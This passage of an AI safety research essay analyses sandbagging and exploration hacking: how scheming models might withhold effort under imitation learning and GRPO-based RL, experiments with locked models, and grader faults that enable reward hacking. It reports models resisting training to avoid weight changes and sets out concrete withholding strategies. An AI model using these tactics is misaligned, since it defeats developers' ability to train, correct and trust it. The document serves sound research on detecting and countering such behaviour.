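Roger and Greenblatt describe the results as a moderate reason to doubt that scheming models could sandbag effectively on the kinds of task they studied. They also see the results as evidence that Carlsmith's bolder hypothesis, that models cannot sandbag on tasks people can check, is roughly right in practice for many tasks, though probably wrong in general. That reading seems fair, but the results give much less support to claims about tasks people can't check, because every experiment relied on known answers, tests or reference explanations, either to provide good demonstrations or to reward good work. The coding experiments also excluded any problem that GPT-4 could not solve.

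Password-locked models also differ from scheming models in how they might respond to training. A password-locked model follows a simple rule that its makers trained into it, and has no reason to keep following the rule once training pushes against it. A scheming model might try to influence what it learns from each round of training. Roger and Greenblatt propose testing for this by having a team of researchers play the adversary and periodically retrain the model during RL, as long as it still fits the training data well enough. They think a method must pass a test like this before developers can rely on RL against a model that may be scheming.

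The locked models had also trained directly on examples of strong answers, which probably made those answers easy to recover. A model with research ideas better than any human's would not have seen such ideas in its training data and would have to reason its way to them. Roger suggests an experiment closer to this case. A model that is good at mathematics and good at Welsh can probably do mathematics in Welsh without having seen much of it, so researchers could train it to do badly at that combination and then try to recover the ability. He and his colleagues had not run the experiment when he proposed it in January 2025.

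The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and are now old. Roger said he would be shocked if the imitation results differed much in larger models. He was less sure about RL, because larger models may be better at recognising good work but also better at reliably imitating weak work.

Roger and Greenblatt also expect imitation to work efficiently on scheming models built like current ones. They think 100 optimal demonstrations would likely close 95% of the gap on any set of tasks as narrow as the mathematics problems. A demonstration is optimal if it is close to how the model itself would do the task at its best. Nobody has such a demonstration for research ideas worth 90.

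### Demonstrations that show the answer but not the reasoning

Demonstrations are harder to provide for models that write out their reasoning before answering, as current models usually do. The answer comes from π(*y* | *x*, *z*), where *z* is the reasoning, and its quality depends heavily on *z*. Experts seldom record their reasoning in full, and Roger doubts that humans could write demonstrations for a new domain that would make a model reason as well as OpenAI's o1, one of the first such models. Future models may be even harder to demonstrate for if they use English in ways that people cannot follow or reason in numbers instead of words.

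A developer could leave the reasoning blank and train the model on the answer alone, but this trains π(*y* | *x*, no reasoning), and in use the model will reason before it answers. The guarantee covers only the conditions of training, so a model that performs well without reasoning could still sandbag when it reasons.

Researchers have compared this approach with two alternatives, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. They instructed the model to sandbag only on Olympiad mathematics problems. A weaker trusted model, gpt-4.1-nano, wrote the demonstrations. Most of the training used other tasks, such as programming, to simulate a situation in which developers have no good answers for the work they care about.

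One alternative was to let gpt-oss-20b write its own reasoning and then train it on the trusted model's answer. This consistently made gpt-oss-20b less capable, because the reasoning and the answer often disagreed, so it was in effect learning to ignore its own plans. For one programming problem, it planned to start by building a table of prime factors, but the trusted model's program took a different approach. When the researchers removed examples with such disagreements, the damage largely disappeared. But they could find these examples only because they could read the reasoning, and on open-ended work the reasoning and the answer might never match exactly.

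The other alternative was to train the reasoning itself with RL. The reward was higher when the model's reasoning made the demonstrated answer more probable:

reward = log π(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Training on demonstrations recovered nearly full performance when the demonstrations were Olympiad solutions that the same model wrote without the instruction to sandbag, but it failed when they were the trusted model's solutions. The method therefore worked only when the developer already had the honest work that the training was meant to obtain.

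Leaving the reasoning blank looked the most promising of the three, and training on answers to other tasks recovered a substantial part of the hidden mathematical performance. The researchers warned against taking this as a success, because the training had made the model worse at following its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which contained the instruction to sandbag. The model also became less likely to obey harmless instructions there, such as to use a certain word three times.

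A control experiment supports their explanation. One version of the training used demonstrations that ignored users' requests to sandbag on programming problems, while the control used demonstrations that ignored requests to write code comments in pirate speak. Both restored performance on the Olympiad problems, so the model had not learned anything specific about sandbagging. A model that held back for reasons of its own would not depend on a system prompt, so there is no reason to expect this training to work on it. The researchers would have preferred to test models with sandbagging trained into them, but had trouble making any that withstood even weak countermeasures.

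Training on answers alone can also leave a model with reasoning that doesn't match its answers, even when the model isn't sandbagging. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* compared ways of preparing a language model to play chess before RL. Training it to predict the best move directly led to the strongest play after RL, but the model's stated reasoning was inconsistent with the moves it chose. Training on sequences of several moves led to comparable play, with reasoning that matched the moves. A developer can ignore the reasoning in chess and count wins, but someone who receives a research proposal usually has to judge it by the argument for it.

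Even when demonstrations include the reasoning, a model that performs better after imitating them can end up worse after RL than one that looked weaker at first. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to steps that are correct but that the model would be unlikely to take on its own. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* likewise found that scores after imitation do not reliably predict the gains from later RL, and that RL sometimes gave substantially worse results after imitation than when it started from the base model. Both papers concern tasks with checkable answers, where a developer can at least measure the final result and try different demonstrations.

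## How a model can keep reinforcement learning from improving it

In the running example, demonstrations can secure work worth at most 60, so a developer who wants better work has to use RL on the model's own outputs. Whether the model can keep its best ideas out of those outputs for a whole training run depends on how often it includes one by mistake and on how the training algorithm turns scores into weight updates.

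### Scoring answers against one another

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular RL algorithm for models that reason before they answer. Like basic RL, it samples a group of answers to each task and subtracts their average score, but it also divides by the spread of the scores. The result is each answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − group's mean score) / (group's standard deviation + ε)

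Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A separate penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, usually a copy of the model made before training.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and one answer in a group of eight is correct. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The advantage is 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65, for the correct answer and −0.125/0.33, or about −0.38, for each wrong answer. If four of the eight were correct, the advantages would be 1 and −1. GRPO therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

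If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, and only the penalty still acts on the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If seven lists of research ideas score 50 and one scores 51, the higher-scoring list gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer among eight. Low scores alone therefore don't prevent a model from improving. To avoid improvement, the model has to keep the scores equal or ensure that the differences don't push training towards its best work.

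### How rarely good work must appear

Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes exploration hacking as putting very low probability on some actions that would do well. The more answers are sampled in training, the lower that probability must be. A hypothetical run of 500 steps, with 32 tasks per step and eight answers per task, produces 128,000 answers. The results below assume that each answer has the same chance of containing the good work.

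| Chance per answer | Expected successes in 128,000 answers | Chance of at least one in 128,000 | Chance of at least one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 128 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.3 | 72% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 12% | 0.1% |

Even thirteen successes can matter, because each one can make the next more likely. At a success rate of one in 10,000, the first success takes about 39 steps on average. If every success doubled the chance of another, the next would take about 20 steps and the one after that about 10, and good work would be common after roughly 80 steps in total. With a 10% increase per success, this would take about 430 steps, which still fits within the run. With a 1% increase, it would take about 3,900 steps, far longer than the run. These figures assume that success on one task also makes success on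 the others more likely, which depends on how similar the tasks are.

To keep a run of this size from improving it, a model would need to produce good work closer to once in a million answers than once in 10,000. This resistance is easier on research tasks, because reliable scores are so expensive. At about $2,700 per trial, as in the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 128,000 scores would cost about $346 million. A developer who can afford only 1,000 trials would probably never see good work from a model that produces it once in 10,000 answers.

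### What a model would need to resist training

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines the behaviour as an agent strategically altering its exploration during RL to influence the outcome of training. The formal definition requires that, on a meaningful share of the training tasks, the model almost never produces the outputs the developer wants to reinforce. The model must also be able to produce them, which would show up under a similar prompt or after a small change to its weights.

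This definition covers models that fail at everything, models that let their scores rise but stop well short of their best, and models that earn high scores only with outputs that also reinforce values they want to keep. If a model fails completely, the developer sees a flat reward curve and may conclude that the model can't learn the task, but if it stops partway, the run looks successful.

Jang and colleagues break the behaviour down into five abilities and tendencies, each depending on the ones before it. The model must recognise that it is in RL training and that its scores will change its weights. It must tend to think strategically about this, and be able to work out a plan, for example by choosing which answers to avoid. It must then act on the plan consistently, and keep doing so while training changes it. The researchers tested this last ability by creating models that resist RL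 training.

### RL on models trained to underperform

They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, to underperform on certain tasks, then used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to try to recover the lost performance. They call the fine-tuned models "locked". KernelBench tests whether a model can write faster code for graphics processors, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming problems with an average of 5.6 tests each. Both stand in for AI research that a misaligned model might withhold effort on. WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, stands in for tests of dangerous abilities.

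Some of the models underperformed on every question of a given kind. Others did so only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt, so the researchers could test them without it to confirm that they still had the ability. On BigCodeBench, one such model passed about 65% of test cases without the cue and about 20% with it.

| Task | Model | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Only instructed to underperform | Normal performance returned within 100 steps |
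| KernelBench | Fine-tuned to underperform | Performance stayed well below normal for over 500 steps |
| WMDP-Bio | Locked, with varied wrong answers | Accuracy rose from 25%, the level of guessing, to over 50% |
| WMDP-Bio | Locked, with consistent answers | Accuracy stayed flat |
| BigCodeBench, with the cue | Weakly locked | Performance rose to two or three times its starting level |
| BigCodeBench, with the cue | Strongly locked | Performance changed little |
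| WMDP-Bio with a search tool, with the cue | Locked | Accuracy fell |

The first two WMDP-Bio results follow from the way GRPO calculates advantages. Only the model with consistent answers resisted training, although it kept to its approach just 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the model with varied answers. Its answers to any one question were mostly the same, so they mostly earned the same score and GRPO had little to reinforce. When the researchers doubled the group size from four to eight, the consistent model still usually resisted, but in one run it stopped resisting after roughly 500 steps.

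Finer scores make resistance harder for the same reason. Suppose eight programs all fail overall, but two pass one test each and a third passes two. An all-or-nothing score gives every program a zero and produces no advantages. If the score is the number of tests passed, the best program gets an advantage of about 2.1. Jang and colleagues found it harder to create resistant models for the programming tasks than for multiple-choice questions. But finer scores did not always overcome resistance. The strongly locked model on BigCodeBench still resisted training when the researchers varied the training settings, including sampling more randomly.

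These results are worse for the developer than the 2024 results, in which RL recovered much of the hidden performance of password-locked models as long as their weak answers were sometimes right. The older models imitated a weaker model, while the new ones reasoned about how to underperform.

The locked model with the search tool also learned selectively. RL made it more accurate when the cue was absent but less accurate when the cue was present, even though accuracy earned most of the reward. Using the tool also earned some reward, and the model learned to use it more, which may partly explain the result.

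All of these experiments used one family of models and one implementation of GRPO, and Jang and colleagues needed a lot of trial and error to make models that resisted reliably. They suspect, but did not test, that GRPO is easier to resist than algorithms that train a separate network to predict scores, because a model that fails on every answer in a group also lowers the average that GRPO compares those answers with. Although the experiments show that a model can resist RL, they don't show that one would learn to without the researchers' help.

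### Recovering the performance that RL missed

SFT quickly restored the performance of the same locked models. On WMDP-Bio with the search tool, Jang and colleagues used 2,560 examples of full, honest work, and accuracy with the cue rose from 80% to 98% in ten steps. On BigCodeBench, the examples came from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model standing in for a trusted model. They kept the half of its solutions that passed the most tests, about 5,000 in all. The weakly locked model returned to normal performance after about 80 steps and the strongly locked one after about 100.

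However, both experiments used examples that would be hard to get for research. The BigCodeBench examples came from a model that was reasonably good at the problems, and the researchers had tests to pick out its better solutions. They warn that the result might have been different with a teacher that solved only about 5% of the problems, and they left training on weaker models' work or on easier tasks to future research. In a summary of the paper, Jang, Falck and colleagues call the assumptions behind this countermeasure optimistic because, for the abilities that most concern them, good demonstrations are what developers want RL to find.

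Adding random noise to the weights also disrupted the locks. As the researchers increased the noise, performance on BigCodeBench declined steadily without the cue, but with the cue it improved at moderate noise levels before collapsing. Noise is unlikely to improve a model that lacks the ability, so an improvement is evidence that the model was holding back.

This test may overstate how well the method works. The researchers added noise only to the small set of extra weights they had trained, which included the lock. A model that became a schemer during ordinary training would have no such separate set of weights. A developer also needs reliable scores to notice an improvement, and such scores are scarce for research ideas. Redwood Research has suggested using noise during RL to force a model to explore more, though it reports negative initial results.

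A separate model, GPT-5-mini, could also tell the locked models from honestly weak ones by reading only their final outputs. Jang and colleagues do not expect this to last, because their locked models reasoned openly about underperforming and future models might not.

### Whether current models would try

To find out whether models would resist without special training, Jang and colleagues tested commercial models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told each model that it was in RL training and gave it a possible motive to underperform. In some versions, they also encouraged strategic thinking or suggested a strategy.

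Models told only about the training mostly answered honestly, or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons. With the most encouragement, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some of their reasoning the models explicitly mentioned avoiding changes to their weights. Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the models a persona opposed to AI safety work and asked them to assess filters for harmful content.

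In another version, 12 models had to discover the information by reading files. A model judge classified between 18% and 23% of the responses as exploration hacking, depending on how much the files revealed. Many models thought about the training but did nothing to resist it. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can plan such resistance but have little tendency to carry it out. That seems reasonable, although 18% is a lot for the files that revealed the least. None of these tests involved actual training, so they can't show whether a model would keep resisting for hundreds of steps.

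### When good work is easy to withhold

Redwood Research expects exploration hacking to be easy when the model already knows which output would earn a high score and when that output is very different from its poor ones. Suppose a model discovered an unknown security flaw in Linux while training on the system's code, and a developer now rewards it for breaking into Linux machines. If the model reliably avoids using the flaw, RL has no exploit to reinforce. Sampling more randomly doesn't help much, because a working exploit is too specific to write by accident.

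A secret passphrase is an even clearer case. Suppose copies of a model share a phrase and start misbehaving when they read it. A developer can check whether a text contains the phrase by showing it to another copy and watching what happens. The model can write the phrase, and people can check whether it has, so Carlsmith's bolder hypothesis implies that training should be able to extract it. But the model can prevent this just by never writing the phrase. If the phrase is six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁴ possibilities, so no training run would find the right one by chance, and a near miss would get no partial score.

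No one knows whether any model has such a phrase, and Carlsmith's hypothesis allows for rare exceptions. The example still shows that a reliable check is not enough. It also shows why exceptions are hard to rule out, because a developer whose training run finds no phrase can't tell whether it is well hidden or doesn't exist.

Exploration hacking becomes harder when the model doesn't know which outputs would score well, because it may produce one by accident. Redwood Research describes a way around this. A model that has ten plausible approaches to a problem and doesn't know which is best can pick one and always use it, so neither the model nor the developer finds out whether another would have worked better. A model can use this strategy to avoid developing an ability, but not to hide one it already has.

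A model also has more trouble avoiding good answers that closely resemble mediocre ones, because training that makes a mediocre answer more likely can do the same for a similar but better one. The model may therefore have to avoid some of the mediocre answers too, which loses it more reward and gives it more chances to produce an answer it meant to avoid.

### The difficulty of never slipping

The researcher Carl Shulman argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that models would find this kind of pressure very hard to resist. He compares a scheming model to a conspiracy whose members must always give the authorities whichever report would be rated highest, even though evidence of the conspiracy would raise the rating. No human conspiracy has had to survive under that condition. RL also strengthens any of the many small random variations in behaviour that happen to help the developer. Shulman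 thinks it relatively unlikely that models could systematically sandbag while being directly rewarded for good work, though he wants researchers to test this.

Shulman adds that deception takes constant effort. An honest person can remember what they were thinking, but someone with a hidden motive has to invent a consistent story for each occasion. He suggests that people evolved moral motives partly because the easiest way to seem trustworthy all the time is to be fairly trustworthy. Training might push a model in the same direction. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a person who got a shock for every detected lie might just learn to lie better. Shulman answered that developers can also search for situations that expose a model's intentions, and reward the model for helping with the search.

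His argument depends on the model sometimes helping by accident. The experiments by Jang and colleagues fit this. RL quickly improved a model that had only been told to underperform. It also improved a weakly locked model but had little effect on a strongly locked one. It remains uncertain whether a model could develop such strong self-control on its own.

Improving a model on many tasks may not weaken its resistance on the rest. The cue experiments mixed prompts with and without the cue in the same training run, and the strongly locked model kept resisting whenever the cue appeared. But that resistance came from deliberate fine-tuning, and a model that had to work out its own strategy might resist less consistently.

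### Withholding research ideas

A model often can't tell which of its research ideas is best. Experts usually can't either. The scores they gave ideas before a trial barely predicted the scores afterwards. Suppose a model thinks of ten ideas and leaves out the one it believes is best. If its judgement is no better than chance, the best idea will still be among the other nine 90% of the time. This suggests that a model would struggle to withhold its best research by leaving out individual ideas. For this reason, Redwood Research is not very worried about models that deliberately underperform.

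A model can avoid the best idea without knowing which one it is, as long as it knows that some ideas are ordinary. A model asked how to test for deception could choose one ordinary approach, such as rephrasing the same question and looking for contradictions, and propose it every time. RL would then make the model better at that approach without revealing whether another was more promising.

A developer can counter this by assigning a different approach to each of the eight samples, so that the model can't avoid the best approach just by never choosing it. The model would have to do poor work on all eight without knowing which one matters. Pooling samples from several models may also help, since the models would all need to settle on the same approach.

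RL can make progress when a better idea is a small improvement on a worse one. A proposal worth 50 points might become worth 52 with a better control group and 55 with a second way of measuring the result. The model could make either change by accident, and GRPO would strongly reinforce even a two-point gain. An idea that depends on a single unusual insight may not be reachable through small improvements.

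Some of the most valuable ideas for alignment research could be of that kind. A model that deceives its users might know which signs it uses to recognise a test, and therefore which test would catch it. That knowledge would be very useful to the developer, but the model would know exactly what to withhold, and routine proposals would be unlikely to contain it by chance. If the model understands its own behaviour well, which it may not, exploration hacking is easiest on some of the research where honest help matters most.

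The model could also let training raise the quality of its work from 50 to 60 and then stop improving, and the reward curve would look like that of a model reaching its limit.

In response to worries about ideas beyond human ability, Shulman argues that developers could gain a lot without them. He points out that only a few hundred people were working on preventing AI catastrophe in 2023, and that much of the work people already knew how to do was still undone. A large amount of honest work at the level of 60 could therefore be very useful, even if the model never revealed anything better.

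To train the model past a score of 60, the developer needs it to accidentally produce better work than it intended, and the grader to recognize that the work is better. If one response in a group of eight contains an idea worth 90 points but the grader gives all eight a 50, that response's advantage is zero, so training doesn't reinforce it.

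## Training on a grader that cannot recognise the best work

A grader's score can go wrong in three ways. Random error pushes it up or down by chance. A ceiling is a level of quality above which better work earns no more. Bias rewards something other than quality, such as polished writing. Together they give:

score = min(quality, ceiling) + bias + random error

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar formula, without the ceiling, for language models used as graders. It defines reward hacking as training that keeps increasing the bias term instead of true quality. The model being trained then earns a high score without doing the work the score should measure.

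### Random error

Suppose the only fault of the grader in the running example is random error with a standard deviation of 10. A proposal worth 60 usually scores between 50 and 70, and one worth 90 usually scores between 80 and 100. The worse proposal gets the higher score in only about 2% of comparisons. If the developer averages 25 gradings of each proposal, the standard deviation of the average falls to 2.

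RL does much the same averaging over a whole run, because an error that favours a weak response in one group is as likely to favour a strong one in another. For a checker that only accepts or rejects, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, calculate how much of the signal survives. If the checker accepts a share ρ₀ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ₁ of correct ones, then

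average reward = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × true reward + ρ₀

If a grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The gap is 0.7 instead of the 1 that an error-free grader would give, so training still favours correct answers, but less strongly. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors mainly slow learning as long as this gap is positive. If the gap is zero, training favours neither correct nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

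Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of random errors by training Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 374 short programming problems. They reversed every test result for randomly chosen groups of answers, then used correct tests to measure the trained model on 90 other problems. Its average score was 0.890 after training without errors. The score stayed within one percentage point of that when they reversed up to 20% of groups, fell by two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. They ran too few repetitions to rule out somewhat larger losses.

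Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it, so when 30% of groups are reversed, the average push is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of its normal size. Reversing individual answers did more damage. At a rate of 10%, the model's best score was 0.864 with individual answers reversed and 0.891 with whole groups reversed, though the lower figure comes from only two runs.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that random errors can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed or a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Random error is still the least worrying of the three faults, because a developer can reduce it by paying for more scores.

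### A ceiling

Now suppose the same grader recognises quality only up to 60. Work worth 60 and work worth 90 both earn 60 on average, so no number of gradings will separate them. Sampling more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one doesn't help either. Software tests that accept some faulty programs create a similar limit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a finding that such tests cap what a developer can gain by resampling until a program passes, however much computing power is available.

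A less strict ceiling might give work worth 90 an average score of 63. To detect the difference between that and 60, a researcher would need

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 3² ≈ 175

gradings of each kind of work. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 32 minutes per grading, the average time that reviewers took in the Stanford study, the 350 gradings would take about 187 hours. With no ceiling, the two kinds of work would score 30 points apart and two gradings of each would be enough.

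RL can learn from a difference in quality long before anyone could show that the difference exists, because it adds up small updates without testing them for significance. Suppose one response in each group of eight is worth 90 and the others are worth 60. Without random error in the grades, GRPO would give the better response an advantage of 2.65. With the grader's random error, the advantage averages about 0.3 and varies by about 1 from group to group. Over 100 groups, the better responses' advantages add up to about 30 on average, while random error typically shifts that total by only about 10.

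The calculation therefore shows that a model can learn from such a grader, but only with a lot of grading. The 100 groups need 800 gradings, or about 430 hours of reviewing. If the model produces 90-point work only once in 1,000 responses, collecting 100 examples takes about 100,000 gradings, unless training on the first few makes such work more common.

Real graders may get worse on harder problems and on work from stronger models, where a developer needs them most. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that checked answers without seeing the correct ones. It rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest quarter. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17%. Gupta and Joshi did not use the checker for training, but their results suggest that a grader that works well on 50-point proposals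 may fail on 90-point ones. Experts who judge research ideas from a description may have a similar problem, since they barely agree on which ideas are best.

### Bias

Suppose the grader also gives polished writing five extra points. The effect depends heavily on whether there is a ceiling.

| Average score | Plain work worth 60 | Polished work worth 60 | Plain work worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 60 | 60 | 90 |
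| Strict ceiling | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Less strict ceiling | 60 | 60 | 63 |
| Polish bonus, no ceiling | 60 | 65 | 90 |
| Polish bonus, strict ceiling | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| Polish bonus, less strict ceiling | 60 | 65 | 63 |

If the grader recognises quality at every level, polish only changes the order of proposals within five points of each other. Under either ceiling, polished work worth 60 scores higher than plain work worth 90, and RL trains the model to polish its writing.

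Extra gradings make this worse. Detecting a five-point bonus for polish takes about 63 gradings of each kind, while detecting the three points that better work earns takes 175. A model trained with RL would therefore usually learn to add polish before it learned to improve the ideas.

### An experiment with all three faults

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) introduced each kind of fault into a grader in turn. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. This task has exact answers, so they could compare the faulty reward with the model's true accuracy. With a correct grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90% in 500 steps.

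| The grader's error | Closest fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes at random | Random error | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Ceiling | Rose, then stopped well short |
| Accepts close answers only if they are too high, or only if they are too low | Ceiling and bias | Usually ended lower still |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Bias | Rose, then stopped short |
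| Accepts anything containing "python" | Bias | Collapsed to almost zero |

The near-miss grader is the closest match to the running example. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, because the model had learned to get close. Almost every response in a group then earned the same reward, so GRPO-style training had little to reinforce. The run with a correct grader showed that the model could have become much more accurate, but the near-miss grader's reward did not push it to improve further.

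The one-sided version accepted half as wide a range of wrong answers, so it made fewer mistakes at the start of training. But it did more harm, because it rewarded the model for consistently overestimating or underestimating. A developer who chose a grader by its initial error rate would have picked the worse one.

The two keywords have different effects because of what else the model does when it uses them. Egashira and colleagues measure this by averaging the advantages that a correct grader would have given to the responses containing each keyword. Responses beginning with "Certainly" mostly solved the problem properly. Responses containing "python" tended to include a program that the model could not run, followed by an invented output, so rewarding that word trained the model to stop doing the arithmetic. By this measure, a bonus for polish would probably stall progress on research proposals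 without destroying it, as long as polished proposals tend to be at least as good as plain ones.

If the model rarely used a keyword, and usually with wrong answers, it tended to stop using it before the faulty reward could reinforce it. Faults that wrongly reject good answers were also less harmful. When Egashira and colleagues made the grader reject every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy still rose.

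### Errors that repeat

Many grading errors that look random are systematic, because the grader makes the same mistake every time it sees the same answer. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) challenged earlier claims that models could learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. They rechecked a dataset of supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16% were correct. They removed those and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on the rest. Its accuracy on a standard set of problems was nine points lower than with correct keys, and similar to its accuracy when the reward only checked the format of the answer.

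The wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, so the reward encouraged errors it was already likely to make. A developer who uses one copy of a model to grade another copy's research could create the same problem. Real datasets also contain repeated errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries and had to correct 372. Across five models, training on the uncorrected examples lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

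These results don't contradict those of Plesner and colleagues, who drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem. They also replaced the tests with model judges, whose errors can follow a pattern. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model reached a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with correct tests. With a four-billion-parameter judge, it reached only 0.704, though this was still well above the 0.487 it scored before training. A weak grader can therefore be worth using even if the model learns much less than it could. They did only one training run with each judge and could not tell which of a judge's faults lowered the score.

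### Reward hacking in open-ended work

For open-ended work, developers often write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model judge whether a response meets each one. A rubric for proposed tests of deception might award points for a control group, a large sample and a clear measure of lying. An ordinary proposal can meet every criterion, so a proposal with a much better central idea can't score higher.

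Training against rubrics also produces reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier observations that models add long self-evaluations to fool the judge. It also cites a concern that rewards are especially unreliable among the highest-scoring responses, where a grader's ceiling would matter. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports runs in which the training reward diverged from a measure of quality not used in training.

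Gupta and Joshi give figures from a study of models trained to answer medical questions. With a weak judge, 39% of the rubric criteria for which the model newly gained credit were wrongly credited early in training, and 65% later. With a stronger judge, this share did not rise. But when other judges compared responses without the rubric, they preferred those of the model from before this training on 78% of prompts. The stronger judge applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric left out much of what made an answer good.

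Some biases are so easy to exploit that training collapses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to approve generic openings, and after training 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. A developer would notice either failure by reading a few outputs.

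When researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases, models learned to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 training steps. The models took longer to find biases that were less closely connected to the task. In another study, models trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used to check for reward hacking. One of these models won 90% of its comparisons in creative writing. A developer who used a second judge to check research proposals could be misled in the same way.

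The models in these studies were following the reward and showed no sign of hiding better work. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics problems.

### Misled human evaluators

People can be fooled as well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgements, usually through a reward model that learns to predict them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) argued that this training can make models more convincing without making them correct more often.

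The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using two different reward models. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two easiest of about 34 tests per problem. This reward was based on a pilot study in which people checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

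| Task | Increase in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. In their answers about the stories, they cited invented evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on simple tests that the programs could pass. The story experiments mainly concern bias, since the reward favoured persuasive arguments. The programming experiment also had a ceiling, because a program's passing the other 32 tests added nothing to its reward.

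For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the earlier paper's code and found serious problems. The training program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model could not learn to answer correctly. The reward models received none of the story text, so their scores could not measure whether an answer was correct.

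Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy was close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, though they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also lost text.

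The reanalysis greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But the flaw in the original experiment about stories, that graders couldn't tell whether an answer was right, is normal when people grade new research ideas. The experiment is less comparable to sandbagging, because its model usually lacked the information to do better, whereas a sandbagging model would have it.

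### Sandbagging without exploration hacking

Models with no motive to hold back stopped improving once the reward no longer distinguished good work from better work. A model with such a motive would find it much easier to hold back under this kind of grader than under a reliable one.

With a reliable grader, the model has to use exploration hacking and can make almost no slips over a long training run. With a strict ceiling at 60, it can improve its work from 50 to 60, earn the highest average score available and stop there. It can even produce a 90-point idea occasionally, because that idea earns no more on average than the rest of its group.

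The ceiling removes the pressure that might have corrected a model that was holding back, but it does not cause the sandbagging. A model that already delivered work worth 90 would earn the same score as one that delivered work worth 60, so the reward would not push it down to 60.

The less strict ceiling leaves the model less freedom, because every 90-point idea that slips out earns about three extra points and training slightly favours it. Polishing its ordinary work would protect the model only for a while. Once all eight responses in a group are polished, they receive the same five-point bonus, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average. The three points for better work then count again, and the model has to keep its best ideas rare. But the average advantage is about 0.3 instead of 2.65, so each slip moves the model only about a ninth as far, and it can let many more of them through.

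## Ways to obtain better outputs to train on

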